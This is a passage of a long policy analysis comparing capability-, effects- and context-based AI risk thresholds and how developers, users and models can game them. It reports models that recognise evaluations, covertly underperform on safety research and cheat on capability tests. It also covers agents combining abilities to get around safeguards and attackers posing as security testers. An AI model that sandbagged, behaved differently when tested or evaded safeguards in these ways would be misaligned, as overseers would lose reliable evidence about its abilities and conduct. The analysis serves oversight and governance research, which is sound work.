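The 2012 US biology policy listed 15 agents but not horsepox. People who write thresholds for AI risk similar omissions, because they mostly have a single chatbot in mind. Four kinds of system already fit such thresholds badly: a known model with new tools or more computing time, a group of models working together, a narrow scientific model, and a downloadable model that outsiders have modified. The table shows what people would learn about each one, and when, using only one approach.

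| System | Capability threshold | Effects-based threshold | Context-based threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known model, new tools or more time | Testers find the gain before use, if they repeat the tests | Analysts estimate the change or wait for incidents | The operator knows of the change at once, but not what the model can now do |
| Group of models | Testers miss the danger if they test each model alone | Harm counts whichever model caused it, but usually afterwards | The operator can limit contact between models beforehand, unless they find their own channels |
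| Narrow scientific model | General tests show nothing; specialists can build a test before release | The same limit applies, but there is little record to estimate from | Officials can check the users and the stated purpose beforehand |
| Modified downloadable model | The developer can try likely modifications before release; nobody has to test later ones | Harm appears after release, often with no traceable source | The developer knows at release that anyone can use it, and little after that |

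### A known model with new tools or more time

*Beyond Training* (2026) describes several ways to make an old model more capable without training it further. A company can let the model reason for longer, have it produce many answers, or build it into scaffolding, which is software that runs the model in a loop with tools and a memory. The ability then lies in the scaffolding as much as in the model, and a count of the operations used in training does not capture it.

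In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how computing time affects the scores of up to 12 models on seven tests of programming, mathematics, medicine, cybersecurity and expert knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, testers typically allow about 64,000 tokens per attempt. This study allowed 5 million, or 78 times as many. On several tests, scores kept rising well beyond the usual limits. Newer models usually did better with high limits, where they solved harder tasks, so a test with a fixed limit gives a less reliable warning of dangerous capabilities as models improve.

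Some of the gain came from feedback. In one version of the experiment, the testers told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again. People who attack computers get similar feedback because an exploit either works or fails, but most scientific questions have no known answer to check against.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report a curve of scores against computing time instead of a single score. A company could then see how more computing time would affect the scores before allowing it. New tools still require new tests, and the only sign that a test is due may be that the setting has changed.

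No test can cover everything an agent with tools might do, though. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, treat an agent as a model that repeatedly sends programs to a computer to run. An agent could run a harmless program and then, if that program ever finishes, run a dangerous one. This agent is dangerous exactly when the harmless program finishes. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will finish, so no method can determine, for every agent, whether it will run something dangerous. If memory and time are limited, the question can be answered in principle, but answering it can still take an impractical amount of computing.

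This rules out a method that gives the right verdict on every possible agent. Testers can still learn a lot about one agent doing one job, so it is a better argument against safety certificates than against thresholds. The difficulty also comes from connecting the model to a computer that runs any command the model outputs. An operator can avoid much of this difficulty by withholding that tool, but the agent would be much less useful.

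### Models that work together

*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a team of agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a test of cyber vulnerabilities. If a single agent solved 10% of the tasks, a team would solve 43% at that ratio. A company with a threshold of 30% would pass the model if it tested only a single agent.

Franco and Gershenson also prove that a group can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. For example, one agent might be able to write programs but not run them, while another can run programs but not write them. Together they could carry out a new attack that neither could carry out alone. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) cites earlier work on agents that might combine harmless abilities to get around safeguards and carry out a cyberattack.

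Some group failures don't involve any dangerous ability. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines whether agents give too much weight to the majority or to a designated leader, even when the evidence is mixed. Testing one agent alone wouldn't show whether it follows the majority, because there would be no other agents to form one.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends testing the whole system by putting all the agents in a sandbox, set up as they will be in use, and letting them interact over many rounds. This is good advice when one company controls all the agents, but it is much harder to follow when agents from different companies meet on the open internet, or when nobody expects them to meet at all. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be working alone, so a tester who reproduced the planned set-up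 would have tested them separately, and a context rule would also have classified them as isolated.

An effects-based threshold has an advantage here because it counts damage no matter how the agents divided the work. But it is hard to determine how much damage each company added. Suppose two companies' agents together do $10 million of damage. If the attack needed both agents, removing either would have prevented all of it, so each company added $10 million and the two figures sum to $20 million. If either agent could have done it alone, removing one would have changed nothing, so each company added zero. To limit harm from groups, a regulator would have to set a limit for the whole group, then find someone to hold responsible for it.

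### A model built for one science

A model that designs molecules may not be able to answer a written question, so most chatbot tests would reveal nothing about it. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues collected all the tests they knew of for social and ethical risks from generative AI. About three quarters of the tests were for text, only four were for audio, and none were for video. The survey didn't cover molecules or proteins.

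In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug company, described how easily such a model could become dangerous. Their software normally generated possible medicines and marked down any that looked toxic. As an experiment, the researchers changed it to reward toxicity. In under six hours, it generated about 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers didn't make any of them.

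A capability test could have revealed this danger before anyone used the software, but only if a specialist had thought to reverse the score. An effects-based estimate would have been based on little evidence, because a design harms nobody until someone makes the substance, which takes skill and materials that the software doesn't supply.

Context is usually informative for a narrow model because it has few purposes and its users are often professionals whom officials can identify. In this case, context would have been misleading, because the company had a legitimate purpose and the right staff, yet one small change to the scoring made the model search for poisons instead of medicines.

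### A downloaded model that someone has changed

People who download a model's weights can train it further or connect it to tools that didn't exist when it came out. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) count a model with further training as a new model. Strictly speaking, then, the developer's test results don't apply to it.

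They add, however, that if a small amount of extra training brings out an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it. A developer can test for this before release by training its own model on harmful tasks, with about the budget a serious attacker would have. If the ability appears, the model is over the threshold, even if the downloadable version would never show it by itself.

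This covers only the modifications the developer thinks of and can afford to try. Someone else may do better two years later with new data or better scaffolding, and nobody has to test the result. Waiting for harm is even worse, because the developer may never find out which copy an attacker used. Under a context rule, the developer can tell right away that anyone could use the model for anything, which is a good reason to test it more thoroughly before publishing its weights.

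### What a list of tests leaves out

Capability thresholds have a clear advantage before release because testers can examine a model that nobody outside the company has used, as OpenAI did with Astra. Testers also don't have to predict how people will use it, because one ability serves many purposes. For example, a single test can show that a model finds software flaws, an ability that would help a defender, a thief or an army.

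But testers can only run tests that somebody has thought of. OpenAI builds this limitation into its framework by requiring a risk to be measurable before the company tracks it. The requirement makes sense, since nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold they can't measure. Mowshowitz objects that a policy to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" is doomed, especially for AI that acts on its own. The first version of the framework treated unknown unknowns as a category of threat. Under the second, OpenAI revises the framework once a new danger becomes known, which could be after that danger has done harm.

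OpenAI's Research Categories partly answer the objection, because the company uses them to develop tests for risks it doesn't yet track. But someone has to name those risks too. The attack on Hugging Face was carried out by large numbers of agents coordinating, and none of the five categories is specifically about that, although the one on undermining safeguards covers part of it. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so the requirement may change.

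Even a long list of tests can have large gaps. Weidinger and colleagues found 83 tests for harms such as stereotyping, but 60 of them covered only text, and 14 were about links between gender and occupation. Few or none dealt with discrimination by age, religion or disability.

Testers can also look for dangers without starting from a list. Weidinger and colleagues distinguish directed tests, which measure something chosen in advance, from exploratory tests, in which people probe a system to see what it does. Google DeepMind (2025) says it adds a systematic search for risks to its early warning tests. An exploratory test can reveal an ability that nobody expected, but it doesn't produce a score to compare with a threshold, so someone must still decide how worrying the ability is.

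OpenAI could keep "measurable" as a condition for setting a threshold and drop it as a condition for tracking a risk. It would then have to say what it would do about a serious risk it couldn't measure, something the current rule doesn't require.

### A limit on harm needs a forecast

Lawmakers who set a limit of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage don't have to know what kind of system will cause the harm. The same limit works for a chatbot, a system that designs molecules or a thousand cooperating agents, and it doesn't need rewriting when developers invent something else. Limits based on harm can also cover effects that no single ability explains. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of many people relying on the same few systems, which could make knowledge and creative work more uniform. The effect on any one user might be too small to notice, so researchers would have to look for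 it across society.

The difficulty comes when someone has to decide whether to release a system that has no record. Suppose it has completed 1,000 jobs without a disaster, and each job carries the same independent chance p of causing one. The probability of such a clean record is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore rules out only a risk above roughly 3 in 1,000 per job. To rule out a risk above one in a million, the system would need about 3 million jobs without a disaster. If its owner then gives it a new tool, p may change and the count starts again.

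Analysts can replace the missing record with a forecast. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that adapts engineers' risk assessment to AI. Assessors examine a system's capabilities, its knowledge, the resources it can use and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths from the system to possible harms, and back from harms to the features that could cause them. They then give each risk a band instead of an exact probability.

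This is more systematic than asking experts what worries them, and working backward from harm might reveal a danger that isn't on any list of tests. The bands still depend on judgement about events that nobody has seen. Weidinger and colleagues also suggest learning from comparable technologies, but this helps least with the most unusual systems. So the same limit on harm can apply to any technology, but the evidence that a technology stays within it is weakest when the technology is new.

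### The case for starting with the setting

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a question about safety usually makes no sense until someone specifies a setting. Their clearest example is a phishing email, which may be an ordinary message about a deadline that asks the reader to open an attachment. The danger is in the attachment, which the model that wrote the email had no access to. A developer therefore couldn't stop a model from writing phishing emails without also stopping it from writing ordinary ones.

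Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about biology and disinformation. Most questions someone would ask while making a biological weapon are about general biology. People who spread disinformation can use accurate summaries of real events and add the misleading part themselves. In one study they cite, true but misleading posts increased reluctance to get vaccinated 50 times as much as false posts did. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

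Narayanan and Kapoor limit the claim mainly to deliberate misuse and allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting, and that blanket statements for either side don't help. The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't think work on models is useless.

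The phishing argument is convincing for a model that writes one email. It is weaker for the agents of 2026, which can carry out most of an attack themselves. An agent that writes the email, builds the attachment and uses the stolen password has nearly all the information needed to identify the crime, unless the attacker splits the work between several models. Narayanan and Kapoor also want testers to warn defenders early when AI can automate a complex cyberattack, which calls for a capability test.

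Weidinger and colleagues treat context more formally, evaluating safety in three layers. For misinformation, a capability test measures how often a model gets facts wrong. A human interaction study examines whether people believe the errors, which may depend on who they are and how the product labels its answers. A systemic impact study looks for wider effects, such as a loss of trust in the news, which depend partly on whether a society has fact-checking institutions. Weidinger and colleagues call capability tests "critical, but insufficient", and in 2023 they found few studies of the other two layers.

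Researchers can work on all three layers at once, but for a new system the results will arrive at different times. Testers can measure capability first. Studying interaction requires people who can use the system, and many systemic effects appear only after millions of people have used it.

### Settings that nobody can list

Engineers have long judged safety in context, which works well when they can describe the context. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this downstream safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, and give the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess for particular road layouts and speed limits. Safety work on frontier AI is mostly upstream, because it concerns dangers that aren't tied to one application, such as a model that evades human control.

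Nobody can write a similar description for a general-purpose model. If ten yes-or-no facts were enough to describe a setting, such as whether the model has internet access or whether a person checks its work, there would be

2¹⁰ = 1,024

possible settings. With twenty facts, there would be more than a million. Testers could group similar settings together, but they would have to know which differences matter. Ziosi and colleagues point out that established safety standards expect a company to state a system's intended use, while frontier AI also requires it to anticipate misuse. Methods for doing so remain immature, and most organisations don't list possible misuses systematically.

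Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that defenders don't need a complete list, because an email scanner blocks a dangerous link whoever wrote the message. That is true of familiar attacks, but somebody first has to learn that a new attack is possible, and nobody can learn that from the setting alone. Narayanan and Kapoor also see an advantage in closed models, since a company can monitor requests and detect misuse afterwards. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up that advantage, so it knows least about the setting when it also can't correct a mistake.

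### Can anyone state a capability without a setting?

So far capability has looked like a property of the model, with context added later. Harding and Sharadin offer a definition that complicates this picture. A correct answer isn't enough to show an ability. If a user tells a model to reply "57" to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the reply is correct but says nothing about whether the model can add. A wrong answer doesn't show that an ability is missing either, since a better prompt might have produced the right one. They therefore define an ability roughly like this:

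Model M can do task T if there are some background conditions in which M reliably succeeds whenever it tries to do T.

A model is "trying" to do a task if aiming at the task is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't require a mind. If a model is trying to add, for example, its answer should change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording of the question changes. Background conditions include the prompt and the software around the model.

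The definition is consistent with the distinction between capability and propensity, since training a model to refuse mostly changes how often it tries rather than what it can do. It also explains why showing that a model is dangerous is easier than showing that it is safe. A tester can prove an ability by finding one set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds, but would have to rule out every set of conditions to prove that the ability is absent.

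A model has a capability in this sense only if it can succeed in some setting, though it doesn't matter which. OpenAI included this condition in its account of Astra's Critical rating, which concerns what the model can do "with the right tools and access". Thresholds for biological weapons depend on context in another way too, because they are based on what a novice can do with a model. Harding and Sharadin treat that as a separate question and leave it for other work.

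Whoever writes a capability threshold has to decide which settings count. If any imaginable setting counts, a model might cross the threshold even if it would need more computing power than anyone can buy. If only today's product counts, the threshold won't cover the next tool that someone connects to the model. Sharkey and colleagues' absolute capability is closer to the first choice, and their contextual capability to the second. A drafter could choose something in between, such as any tools and computing time that a well-funded criminal group could obtain. That wording would also cover tools that don't exist yet, but testers would have to retest old models whenever such a group could obtain something better.

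## Which approach can be gamed, and by whom?

Developers, users and the model itself can all game a threshold, which here means getting a more favourable verdict without making anything safer. Even a well-worded threshold depends on evidence, and most of it comes from parties with something to gain or hide. Developers usually test their own models, users state who they are and what they want, and the model produces the answers that testers score.

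### Goodhart's law

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Goodhart's law means that when a metric becomes a target for compliance, people work towards the metric instead of the outcome it is meant to track. For example, if a city judges its fire brigade by average response time, the brigade can improve its average by sending one motorcycle ahead of the engines, while fires do as much damage as before.

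How a developer can game a test depends on what it measures. A low score on a test of dangerous ability makes a model look safe, so the developer benefits from putting little effort into the testing, or from choosing tasks the model fails for reasons unrelated to the danger. On a test of honesty or refusals, the model looks safe if it gets a good score, so the developer benefits from easy questions, or from training the model on questions similar to those in the test.

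*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) separates this kind of gaming, in which the test stays fixed, from a more serious kind, in which whoever is being tested weakens the test itself. It names the second kind after the social scientist Donald Campbell. Measuring more things helps against the first kind but may not help against the second. The paper is about AI agents, and its claims about the second kind are conjectures, but the distinction also applies to companies. A developer that writes its own thresholds and runs its own tests has the opportunity to game them in both ways.

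### Weak tests and low estimates

A capability threshold is less reliable when developers put less effort into testing. Only seven of the twelve frameworks compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include a commitment to bring out a model's full ability. xAI and Magic, the two companies that rely most on benchmark numbers, are not among the seven. This doesn't prove that their tests are weak, and xAI reports that it removes safeguards before measuring dangerous abilities.

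A weak test can also be an honest mistake. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) discloses that the company's earlier refusal results covered only the English prompts in a set that spanned six languages. Readers of the earlier reports could not have noticed this from the scores and learned of it only because xAI told them.

Harm estimates are easier still for a developer to game. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can use the uncertainty in an estimate to get the result they want, "with an added veneer of plausibility". Suppose a company halves its figures for attempted attacks, their chance of success and the harm per success. The estimate falls to an eighth:

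½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛

Halving each of three inputs that are multiplied together cuts an estimate from $8 billion to $1 billion. When each input is uncertain by much more than a factor of two, an outsider would struggle to show that any of the three choices was dishonest.

This makes effects-based thresholds the easiest for developers to game, at least when they rest on forecasts. There is little direct evidence that companies do this, perhaps because they rarely commit to a limit that would make it worthwhile. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research group SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders can verify.

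### What happened to xAI's numbers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did commit to numbers. It had released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. A month later it published a framework with two limits. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest on fewer than half the questions in MASK, a test that compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when asked neutrally. xAI (2025) kept both limits when it revised the framework in December.

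These limits were easy to check, but a model could lie on almost half the questions and still pass. Grok 4 was already within the honesty limit, since xAI reported in the same month that it lied 43% of the time. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, noted that xAI had not tied either limit to a particular threat or safeguard.

| Model and date of xAI's report | Test | Dishonesty rate | Limit in force |
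|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | MASK | 43% | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | MASK | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Modified MASK | 27% | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.9% | No published number |

The test changed twice, which may account for some of the large apparent improvement in scores. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) mentions a "modified version" of MASK without explaining the modification, and suggests that the model had become more honest because it followed instructions better. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives a clear reason for the later change: the original grading counted obvious role-play as lying. The correction is sensible, since an actor playing a liar isn't lying. However, the report gives no score for Grok 4.6 under the old grading, so readers can't tell how much of the fall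 from 27% to 1.9% came from the model and how much from the new rules. xAI could publish scores under both versions for a while, as statisticians often do when they replace a price index.

The limit on restricted questions shows how much depends on the conditions of a test. In November 2025, xAI's filter missed 3% of plain requests for restricted biology, but 20% when testers tried to trick it. The first figure is below 1 in 20 and the second is four times too high, yet the framework didn't specify which condition counted. (The model may still refuse a question that gets past the filter, so neither figure is the final rate of harmful answers.)

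For cyber risk, xAI relied on one benchmark of 40 hacking challenges. Grok 4.20 solved 53% of them, up from 43% for Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model didn't substantially increase risk because it did not exceed "the current frontier of capabilities". Like the competitor clauses, this reasoning compares a model with its rivals. In the same month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's simulated company network. A model could therefore be quite dangerous while still below the frontier.

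xAI also made an exception based on a model's purpose. It set aside concerns about the MASK result for Grok Code Fast 1 because the model was "intended for agentic coding applications". A LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objects that the limit had no such exception, and questions why a coding agent would be outside the risk of losing control. The objection is sound, because a coding agent often has more access to computers than a chatbot does. Declaring a narrow purpose is the simplest way for a developer to game a context-based threshold, including a legal category that rests on declared use. Records of what customers actually do with the model would help to expose a false declaration.

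In June 2026, xAI dropped both numbers and now bases the final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence" (xAI, 2026). The new framework is broader than the old one and requires a full risk assessment at least once a year, estimates of how likely and severe a harm would be, and a margin of safety. xAI says its choice of risks follows Europe's Code of Practice, and it expects to make significant changes as its models become more capable and it gains experience.

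The revision made xAI's decisions harder to check, though it did not simply weaken the framework. In August, the company reported that Grok 4.6 was below the framework's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, but the framework doesn't state those thresholds. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about three times the experts' average. xAI may have good reasons for considering this acceptable, but readers can't compare the score with the threshold.

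### When a revision is gaming

Companies need to be able to revise their frameworks, and all twelve that METR compared provide for updates. But it is hard to tell whether a company is making a change because it has learned something or because it wants an easier rule.

Stelling and colleagues document changes at two companies in 2025. Between February and August, xAI replaced a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases to a statement that it "may" notify them.

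Google's second framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantially faster AI progress, but the third refers only to "historical rates". Google also merged two cyber thresholds, which had included numerical benchmarks, into one level without numbers. It replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". The revision also added a threshold for manipulation, so Google covered more dangers but described some of them less precisely. Google explains in general terms that it expects its levels to "evolve over time" as its analysis improves.

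Stelling and colleagues complain that, without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't tell whether the changes are a form of gaming. They don't accuse either company of it, and they accept that the changes may reflect learning, or may affect only what the companies publish and not what they do.

Anthropic gave much fuller reasons for version 3.0 of its policy, including the collective action problem. It also explained its April and July 2026 clarifications of the threshold for automated research. The July clarification came four months before the dispute over Mythos 5.2 and supported Anthropic's position that the model had not crossed the threshold. The timing justifies scrutiny, but Anthropic had published its argument beforehand, so critics could judge the argument itself. OpenAI also gave a reason for dropping persuasion, though Mowshowitz found it unconvincing.

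None of this shows that a company reworded a threshold because a particular model was about to cross it. A company could remove much of the doubt by testing its next model against both the old and the new wording and publishing both results. If the model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, the company would have to defend the change as it applied to that model.

### Users who lie about their purpose

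Malicious users have little influence over whether a model crosses a capability threshold, because the developer normally tests it before releasing it to them. They may later get more out of the model than the testers did, but that shows the test was weak and doesn't change the rating. They have somewhat more influence over measured effects, because harm isn't counted if a victim never discovers a theft or nobody learns that AI was involved.

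Context-based thresholds are the easiest for users to game, because users supply many of the facts about the context. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers posed as security testers. An authorised tester and a criminal may ask for the same analysis of the same software. The difference is whether the software's owner has agreed, and the model usually has no access to that agreement. Developers can test a model to check claims about its abilities, but not to check whether a user is telling the truth.

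Capability-based frameworks have this weakness too, because companies often relax safeguards for people they trust. xAI's December 2025 framework, for example, allowed some vetted users to get answers that the model would otherwise refuse. A company can therefore rate a model correctly and still give an attacker access to its most dangerous abilities.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for access as security testers, and 10 of them are lying. If the company believes everyone, all 10 get in. If it uses a check that catches 90% of liars but wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants, one liar gets in and about 50 honest testers are shut out. The check is a large improvement, but one skilled attacker may be enough to cause serious harm. Skilled attackers are also the most likely to pass, which is why *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* assumes that vetting is far less effective against states than against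 ordinary criminals.

Companies can detect some false claims by checking facts outside the conversation, such as who the user is, where they work, and whether a system's owner has authorised the user to test it. They can also compare the user's stated purpose with what the account does over time. Neither method works once someone has downloaded the model's weights.

### Models that recognise a test

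AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a recent model almost always considered whether it might be in an evaluation. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that one of the company's models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

These findings make a low capability score harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may not have used it. A high score is still good evidence of ability, provided the model didn't cheat. AISI has found models cheating in capability tests, and it treats its count of detected cases as a lower bound. Capability thresholds are the most exposed to gaming by models, because the model's own output determines the score.

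This problem weakens claims about behaviour even more. A model's good behaviour in a test it recognises is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo Research, which tests AI behaviour, concluded that Astra's awareness of being tested made Apollo's tests much less useful. A company therefore has a weaker case for accepting a risk if it relies on its model seeming well-behaved than if it has good evidence that the model can't do the harm.

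Testers can look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning, but the absence of signs doesn't rule it out. In xAI's audits, Grok 4.20 mentioned the possibility of a test 9% of the time, and the company acknowledged that the model might recognise other tests without mentioning it. Realistic tests and records of real use help because testers can check whether the model behaves the same way in both.

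### Fixed tests and margins for error

If every company had to use the same test with the same tools, computing time and number of attempts, none could get a better result by testing less thoroughly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a minimum threshold that all companies would measure in the same way and could make stricter but not weaker. It argues that when outsiders can't compare thresholds, a company can weaken its own while claiming to be as careful as its rivals, which pressures them to do the same.

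However, developers may train their models to pass a fixed test. Regulators could keep the test conditions fixed but regularly replace the questions and keep some of them secret. An outside body should make any later changes to the conditions, since a company that controlled them could choose ones that let its models pass.

Confidence bounds deal with a different weakness. A test with a limited number of questions gives only an estimate of a model's true rate. MASK has 1,000 questions, and Grok 4.1 was dishonest on 49% of them when it used reasoning. If the questions are like a random sample of the situations that matter, the 95% range is roughly

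0.49 ± 1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 1,000) = 0.49 ± 0.03

or 46% to 52%. Grok 4.1 met xAI's limit, but it would have failed a rule that required the whole range to be below 50%.

Such a rule also rewards thorough testing, because the limit is stricter for a company that tests less. To pass, a model would have to score below about 40% with 100 questions, 47% with 1,000 and 49% with 10,000. Europe's Code of Practice calls for broader safety margins that cover uncertainty and the possible failure of safeguards. A margin for sampling error does not correct for a test that measures the wrong thing or that the model recognises as a test.

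Koessler and colleagues suggest using several outside assessors for harm estimates and asking different people to estimate different steps. One might estimate the chance that a group obtains a pathogen, and another the chance that the group then releases it. Nobody could then easily adjust their own figure to bring the overall estimate below a limit. Regulators could also check the company's estimate or make their own.

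### Auditors, incident reports and fines

An outside auditor needs to see more than the final score to detect weak testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for "deep, secure access to non-public information". Such information could include records of failed attempts, the model's written reasoning and earlier drafts of the thresholds.

Such audits are still uncommon in companies' commitments. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks zero for internal audit. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored highest on outside audits because it promised one every year. In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised a review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that a test took place on time without checking whether it was any good. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found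 that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these still had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows that deeper outside scrutiny is possible.

Employees who run the tests may notice gaming before any auditor does. xAI and Anthropic both promise anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, but eight of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less on encouraging staff to speak up.

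Incident reports can reveal what earlier checks missed. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes oversight as auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The later stages matter more if the early tests become less reliable. Repeated incidents would also make a very low harm estimate difficult to defend. But the developer often knows about an incident first and may prefer not to report it, so the law should punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

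California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the smallest that faces the law's heaviest duties, one maximum fine is 0.2% of revenue. Fines may also encourage companies to write vague promises, which are harder to break. There is no evidence that xAI dropped its numbers for this reason, and it kept them in its December 2025 framework, which stated compliance with the California law. Still, fines for broken promises will work better if the law also sets a minimum for what companies must promise.

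| Approach | Developers | Malicious users | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | **Fairly easy:** weak tests or convenient benchmarks. *Check:* fixed conditions, confidence bounds and outside testers | **Hard:** they can't change the rating. *Check:* retesting when users get more out of a model than testers did | **A growing problem:** withheld effort or cheating. *Check:* test records and written reasoning, though neither is conclusive |
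| Effects | **Easiest:** low estimates of harm. *Check:* separate outside assessors and incident data | **Possible:** hidden harm or hidden use of AI. *Check:* investigations and reports from victims | **Hard for observed damage, easier for forecasts:** misleading test results distort estimates. *Check:* comparison with real incidents |
| Context | **Easy:** a declared purpose that is too narrow. *Check:* records of actual use | **Easiest:** a false identity or purpose. *Check:* outside verification and monitoring over time | **Possible:** different behaviour in tests and in use. *Check:* enforced limits on access and monitoring in use |

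## Can capability start the inquiry and context decide it?

Several companies already use the two approaches in sequence. They investigate a model when it reaches a capability threshold, then consider safeguards, access and the remaining risk when deciding whether to release it.

The Frontier Model Forum found this sequence in its members' frameworks and named its two parts. An enabling capability threshold marks an ability that could enable extreme harm if the company released the model without extra safeguards. If a model has that ability, the company may need to assess it much more closely, but harm won't necessarily follow in the planned setting. An acceptable training or deployment threshold then determines whether the company may release the model, or keep training it, with safeguards in place. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the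 same order for cyber risks, which every member's framework covers.

Meta's 2025 framework gave PhD-level skill in biology as an example of an enabling ability, because a model might need it in a scenario that ends with a biological weapon. But when Meta assigned outcome levels, it considered whether the release would be closed, limited or with downloadable weights, so the same model could get a lower level as a hosted service than as a download.

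Koessler and colleagues would use a risk limit earlier, to set the capability threshold. The companies judge risk after a model has crossed that threshold, and their criteria rely on vague adverbs rather than the numerical limit an aviation regulator would use. In the Forum's survey, Amazon asks whether safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks", Microsoft whether its measures "effectively reduce potential harms", and OpenAI whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

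### Google's process, step by step

Google's framework sets out the sequence in five steps. Suppose Google has trained a model that is very good at cyberattacks.

Google starts by identifying the kinds of risk that could become severe, based on what its models can do, what they tend to do and what resources they can use. Cyber risk is one of them, so Google already has attack scenarios and a critical level to compare the new model with.

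Google next assesses the model's inherent risk, meaning how dangerous it would be without safeguards. It does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It assesses a later version again only if that version has meaningfully new or better abilities that could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. If the model is below every level, Google deems the risk acceptable and the inquiry ends. So if a weak test wrongly places a dangerous model below every level, nobody checks whether its safeguards are good enough either.

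The imagined model is over the cyber level, so Google turns to mitigation. Security measures protect the weights from theft, while deployment measures include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its users and checking who they are. Google recommends a security level in advance but might wait until a model reaches the threshold to choose the specific measures. For cyber, the recommended level is meant to stop theft by insiders and by well-resourced groups other than states. Even this recommendation rests partly on a judgement about the world outside the model. Google thinks that still higher security probably isn't justified, because automated defences and changes in society could limit the damage after a theft.

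In the fourth step, Google assesses the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Its testers try to bypass them, and its staff consider how widely the model will be available, how often people have attempted this kind of misuse, and what rivals' public models can do. A small private release might pass even if a public one would not. Because the model is over a critical level, Google must also write a safety case.

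In the last step, risk acceptance, an internal governance body decides whether the safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of harm to an acceptable level, though Google doesn't say what level is acceptable. The weights must also have the recommended security, unless Google judges that another level of security is adequate or that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

Google's process also has a gap. For misuse, it requires an acceptable residual risk only before external release, not before internal use or further training. For automated research and stealth, it extends the requirement to high-risk internal use, but still not to further training. The security requirement applies throughout. This division is reasonable if the main danger is a malicious customer, but it is much less reassuring after the Hugging Face break-in, which involved no customer.

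OpenAI has since proposed checks at earlier points. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, matches safeguards to the setting, with isolated environments during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against large-scale misuse after release. A company that followed both would repeat the assessment as the model moved from one setting to the next.

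### One model released as two products

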